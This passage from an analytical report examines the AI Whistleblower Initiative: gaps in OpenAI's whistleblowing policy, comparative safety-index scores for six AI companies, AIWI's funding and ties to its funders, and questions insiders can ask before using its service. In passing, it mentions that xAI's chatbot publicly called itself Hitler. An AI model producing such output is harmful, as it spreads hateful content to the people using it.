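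AIWI found other gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI offers no appeal, does not make clear how independent the compliance team is from executives, and does not disclose how it monitors the system. It explains only in an appendix for the European Union that it needs a whistleblower's consent to share their identity. The policy also leaves out some duties under California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to whistleblowers. OpenAI must comply with the law either way, but employees may not know what they can demand.

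The policy also does not protect every conversation with outsiders. Staff may report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI, but it describes these as government bodies, including regulators, the police and Congress. Unauthorised disclosure to other third parties is misconduct. This limit became an issue in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers and said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two co-authors, reports that the researchers deny this and believe they never dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an independent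 evaluator.

Koch treats the dismissals as evidence against letting AI companies police themselves. They are weaker evidence about the whistleblowing policy, since the researchers say they were doing their jobs, not reporting wrongdoing, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the case shows that employees cannot rely on the policy's external reporting clause if they take a safety concern to an independent evaluator instead of a government agency.

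### Where the six companies stand

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent comparison of all six companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows these ratings beside the institute's ratings from late 2025, which did not cover Mistral.

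| Company | What outsiders could read by June 2026 | Score, late 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling rules | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full whistleblowing policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Brief statement on protections | 1.0 | 1.0 |
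| Mistral | Statement that a policy exists | – | 0.5 |

Four of the six companies had still not published a whistleblowing policy, and none had reached Level 2. All six scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

When asked in late 2025 whether its whistleblowing policy was public, Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The code describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but the institute concluded that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. That conclusion is right, because the details an insider needs are in the internal policies.

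In its other answers, Google claimed the deadlines most favourable to whistleblowers of any company in the survey. It said it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and provides an outcome within 90, and that whistleblowers have a right to go to the board or a regulator if it misses these deadlines. If that is true, Google has a better rule than OpenAI, but employees cannot hold the company to it while it appears only in a questionnaire.

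Meta also keeps its policy internal, but says it is developing a procedure for confidential or anonymous reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Its score more than doubled after it answered the survey for the first time, so much of the rise may come from better information about Meta rather than better protection for whistleblowers. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

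In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its whistleblowing policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees. Most company policies apply only to the company's own employees, so this does not explain why xAI kept its policy private. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. Neither did Mistral, though it states publicly that it has a formal policy.

Small differences between the scores mean little. Google's rating rose by 0.7 points although Google reported no changes to its policy. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way communication fell from ten to zero, even though its new policy describes a hotline that lets the company talk with people who report anonymously. A ten on that item would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6, level with Google's. The Index is not fully independent of AIWI's campaign. AIWI supported the Index's research on whistleblowing policies,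 and Stuart Russell sits on the seven-member panel that awards its broader safety grades.

### How much the campaign caused

AIWI plausibly had some influence on OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. It sent the company detailed criticism and discussed it with the leadership, and the next version addressed much of that criticism. But AIWI discloses that OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. OpenAI (2026) did not mention AIWI when it announced the new version.

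Legal requirements may also explain the changes to OpenAI's policy. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks, and the new policy names the statute. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which also applies to OpenAI, could account for the reply deadlines and the compliance team's role as an impartial recipient of reports. OpenAI's offer to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after a case closes is harder to trace to either law. AIWI had criticised OpenAI for leaving whistleblowers without communication, so of all the changes, this is the one it most plausibly influenced.

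Anthropic's case is different because SB 53's requirement for a whistleblowing channel does not explain why a company would publish its rules. AIWI went too far in describing Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. California had legislated less than three months earlier, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI suggests putting the policy on a website as one way to inform staff. The Future of Life Institute had also been calling for publication. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take its Index more seriously, and gave Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of improvement. Google had mostly just answered survey questions, but the example shows that more than one organisation can claim credit for the same progress.

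Google, Meta and xAI faced the same campaign and the same Californian law, SB 53, as Anthropic but had not published their whistleblowing policies by June 2026, so neither the campaign nor the law was enough by itself. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 and told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it expected to share more soon. The campaign probably made publication easier for a company already inclined towards it, but there is no sign yet that it has changed any other company's mind.

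## Funding, independence and grounds for trust

An insider who contacts AIWI may have three separate concerns. AIWI might be too close to the AI companies, it might share its funders' and allies' views on AI risk too fully to give neutral advice, or it might mean well and still fail to keep a source safe. Resolving one concern does not resolve the others, since an organisation that takes no company money can still fail to secure a source's information.

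### Who pays for AIWI

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) calls itself independent, but neither its team page nor the July 2026 guide by Ganz and Koch names a funder. AIWI could easily disclose more. The research group Epoch AI, for example, lists the source, date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more in *Our funding*.

Public information about AIWI's funding comes from a funder and from the host organisation. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for donors, recommended that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and co-founder of Skype, give $251,000 to OAISIS. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the money as general support that would go to Whistleblower-Netzwerk. The recommended amount was 0.7% of the $34.33 million round.

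Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, each estimated how much good every applicant would do with additional money, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each recommender. Software then simulated how the money would be divided under many such delegations. The recommenders discussed the results and revised their estimates. Tallinn made the final decision and could adjust the amounts.

The fund also simulates an average recommender, who gave OAISIS nothing. In a hypothetical round, a project scored at 10 by one of six recommenders and at 1 by the other five would average 2.5 and rank below a project that all six scored at 4. The zero therefore suggests that a few recommenders wanted to fund OAISIS much more than the rest did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, also got zero from the average recommender and was still recommended for $1.6 million,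 so the result is not damning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that a round $15 million larger would have produced another $300,000 for Whistleblower-Netzwerk, presumably for the same project.

The fund warns that some recommendations never become grants, so the charity's accounts are better evidence of what arrived. The accounts published with Whistleblower-Netzwerk's 2025 annual report, *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025*, list €224,405 for AIWI from the National Philanthropic Trust and €40,781 in other donations for it. The trust manages donor-advised funds, through which people can direct gifts to charities without being named as the giver. The German parliament's lobby register lists the trust's British arm as the source but does not name the donor either. At $1.12 to the euro, a rate within the 2025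 range, the trust's payment equals about $251,000. The payment is probably Tallinn's grant, though neither the charity nor the fund has said so.

No AI company appears as a donor in the accounts or the register. This is reassuring, but the charity names only donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of all its gifts, a threshold of about €35,000 in 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). A single unnamed donor could therefore have supplied most of the €40,781. The charity received no public grant above €10,000, so AIWI does not depend on governments.

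AIWI depends heavily on one private source, which supplied 85% of its grants and donations in 2025. AIWI spent about €160,000 that year, added two paid staff and ended December with €105,554, enough for just under eight months at the same rate. Such a large funder can influence a small team without giving instructions, because the team knows it needs the funding renewed. The 2026 accounts should show whether AIWI has found other funders.

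Funding for the project's first year is harder to trace. In 2024, the founders conducted their interviews and launched Third Opinion. The charity recorded no income or spending for the project that year, and the project's bank account held €1.94 at the end of the year, so whoever paid for this work did so outside the charity's project accounts.

### What the host organisation adds

AIWI is a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a charity that receives AIWI's grants, records AIWI's staff costs in its own accounts and answers to the tax office for how it uses the money. The charity was founded in 2006 and has about 100 individual members, who elect the board. Its deputy chair is a retired senior prosecutor. Two internal auditors checked the books up to September 2025 and raised no objections. Their review is a useful check on the bookkeeping, but it provides less assurance than a professional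 outside audit.

The charity also depends financially on AIWI, whose grants and donations made up 72% of its income in 2025. Two years earlier, before the charity took on AIWI and two other new projects, its entire income was €23,690. The charity cannot freely spend money given for AIWI, but the project accounts reimburse it for some overheads. The charity supervises AIWI and would therefore lose income if AIWI left. No critic has raised this, and there is no sign that it has weakened supervision, but given the accounts, it is a fair question for the charity's board.

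### Tallinn's investments and AIWI's allies

Tallinn has also invested in companies whose employees AIWI wants to help. According to Anthropic's announcement, he led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, before Google bought it in 2014. If he still holds his Anthropic shares, a damaging disclosure about the company could cost him money.

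This does not mean that Anthropic influences AIWI, or that Tallinn can see what insiders ask. If anything, AIWI's public record suggests that it is independent of Anthropic. It called Anthropic's whistleblowing policy partial in the headline of its review, and in January 2026 it described OpenAI's as the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. But published reviews cannot show how AIWI would handle a private question that might hurt its main funder's investment. An Anthropic employee has good reason to ask AIWI about that beforehand, and would not need to if AIWI published a funding page.

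Nathan Labenz has donated to AIWI and volunteered for it, and he said on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that he had also helped it raise money. He signed its campaign, and his name comes first in the acknowledgements on its homepage. He was also one of six recommenders in the fund's Main Track, which contributed $197,000 to the OAISIS recommendation. The rest came from the Freedom Track, where one of the three recommenders was Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had covered Third Opinion within about a week of its launch.

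The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes amounts by track rather than by person, so outsiders cannot tell whether either man backed the grant. Nothing in the record suggests impropriety. People who evaluate small AI safety projects often have ties to them, and Labenz was open about his support. But these ties make the grant weak evidence of how people unconnected to AIWI see it.

Tallinn's money also goes to some of AIWI's campaign partners. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, the forum post that announced the campaign, lists 24 signatories. Besides the host, at least six received funding recommendations in the same round, totalling about $1.8 million. One was LASST, which helps pay AI whistleblowers' legal costs. But Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and most of the other established whistleblowing groups are not on the fund's list, so the coalition extends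 well beyond the groups Tallinn funds.

The Future of Life Institute is a closer ally. It signed the campaign and grades AI companies on whistleblowing. Koch wrote a guide to whistleblowing under the EU AI Act with one of its staff and appeared on its podcast. He also recommended the institute's rating framework to forum readers who might want to know what a good policy looks like. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, then used the institute's data to cross-check OpenAI's policy. If both organisations criticise a company, their verdicts are therefore not independent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Tallinn under the Future of Life Institute, so he is connected to it too.

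None of this makes the criticism of the companies wrong. The more likely problem is that AIWI's experts share an outlook. AIWI recruits experts for each question, and if it mostly knows researchers who worry about catastrophic risk, they may call a practice alarming more often than a broader group would. Koch himself has a fairly broad view of what insiders should report, including fraud, discrimination and possible copyright violations, which he treats partly as signs of a reckless company. Users who want a different perspective can suggest an expert from outside the AI safety community.

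### Dealings with AI companies

AIWI has to work with the companies it criticises. It told them about the campaign in advance, offered them help and, as Transformer reported, lobbied them publicly and privately. It showed OpenAI its evaluation of the company's 2024 policy before publishing it and plans to do the same with its full evaluation of the new policy.

AIWI has good reasons to contact the companies it reviews. A policy written for employees may leave out safeguards that exist in practice, and only the company can point them out. Companies are also more likely to talk to a critic who gives them a chance to correct mistakes. OpenAI's next policy addressed much of the criticism. AIWI disclosed these contacts in its review, which makes it easier for readers to judge them.

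AIWI had identified seven problems that it thought would deter well-informed insiders from reporting safety concerns through OpenAI's system, including the legal team's control over complaints. It published the full evaluation on 27 January 2026, 15 days after OpenAI had replaced the policy. Any employee who had relied on the old policy in the meantime got the detailed warning too late. Koch had said on the podcast in August 2025 that the policy read well but could expose insiders to significant risk, though he gave few specifics. AIWI could keep the benefits of advance review and limit the delay by giving companies a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to respond before publication.

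AIWI has withheld other information about individual companies. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that at least one frontier AI company had almost no working monitoring for misuse for three to four weeks after a major release, but he did not name the company. He was probably right to withhold the name, because few people would have known about the failure and naming the company could expose whoever described it.

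Source protection is a weaker reason for silence in two other cases. In July 2025, AIWI wrote that several companies' internal whistleblowing policies probably violated the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and offered details by private message. Koch explained in the comments that this impression came from the little information that was public, so AIWI could have shown its reasoning to every European employee without endangering anyone. AIWI has also not named the company that sent it a cease-and-desist letter, though the letter went directly to AIWI and no insider needs protection. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had expected such a reaction and was comfortable with its legal position. Withholding the name for a few months while talks continue is reasonable, but if the talks have since failed, employees should learn which company it was.

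### Doubts from outside

AIWI has attracted little published criticism. One forum reader supported the campaign but asked how AIWI would get companies to protect whistleblowers. Koch replied that AIWI would start with the business case, then encourage employees to demand transparency, and then use public pressure. He said AIWI had further options it would not reveal yet, and conceded that companies can retaliate even where the law requires internal channels.

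Labenz, a supporter, asked the sharper questions. He pointed out that xAI's chatbot had publicly called itself Hitler and little seemed to follow, and he wondered why a secret revealed by a whistleblower would matter more. Koch answered that disclosures differ greatly in scale, that the public is still better off knowing, and that whistleblowers cannot be the only safeguard. His answer defends transparency in general, but it does not show that a disclosure about AI would lead anyone to act.

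Labenz also asked whether support for whistleblowers might push companies into greater secrecy. Koch accepted that leaks and secrecy can reinforce each other, but argued that companies can become only so secretive because researchers need to share information to do good work. He also argued that European companies improved their internal channels after the law began to protect whistleblowers. This example supports the claim about better channels but does not show whether companies also restricted what their staff could see.

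Press coverage has not tested AIWI's claims much further. The excerpt from The Information on AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances* repeats AIWI's own count of how many recommendations OpenAI had addressed.

### Evidence that AIWI can protect a source

Outsiders can inspect the best evidence for trusting AIWI. Third Opinion runs on open-source software with published security audits, and AIWI says openly that it cannot guarantee anonymity. The host organization has advised whistleblowers for almost two decades, although its advisers are all volunteers and AI is a new field for them.

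AIWI's expert reviewers add credibility to its policy work, but they are less independent than they appear. Of the six people it names as reviewers of OpenAI's old policy, two belong to the host organization, one signed the campaign, and another directs Psst, which also signed it. The other two are Ashley Gjøvik, who says Apple retaliated against her for raising concerns, and Sonya Smallets, an employment lawyer in San Francisco. All six are qualified to comment on a whistleblowing policy, but their involvement does little to show whether AIWI runs a secure server.

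There is little evidence of results. Whistleblower-Netzwerk counts 13 media articles and six press releases for 2025 but does not report how many questions Third Opinion received. A low number would not prove failure, since Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most serious risks to notice them, and that perhaps dozens will ever face a highly critical case. With so few possible users, one mishandled question could do more harm than many good answers could offset. The team is small and relies partly on volunteers, so it has little spare capacity when someone is ill or leaves.

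The host has also described the service misleadingly. Its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 present Third Opinion as a place to submit reports of wrongdoing, while AIWI says the service is not a whistleblowing channel and that users must leave out confidential information. An insider who followed the host's description could send the details that AIWI tells people to withhold.

### What an insider could check first

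An insider can put several questions to AIWI without saying anything about their work:

- Who funds AIWI this year, and do any funders have a stake in a frontier AI company?
- Which legal entity runs the service now, and who can read the questions? AIWI says that Whistleblower-Netzwerk "currently" hosts it, so this could change.
- Do the proposed experts work for, advise or hold shares in any frontier AI company? The insider should ask about all of them, because asking about one would hint at their employer.
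- Which company sent the cease-and-desist letter? Here too, it is safer to ask for the name than to ask whether it was a particular company.

In 2025 AIWI ran social media advertisements aimed at employees of large AI companies. Clicking on one may leave a record with the network, and some networks have ties to AI companies. Meta owns several, and X belongs to the same group as xAI. Typing AIWI's address into the Tor Browser on a private computer avoids leaving that record.

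Anyone who needs legal advice first can contact the organisations the AI Whistleblower Initiative lists and ask whether the initial conversation can be anonymous.
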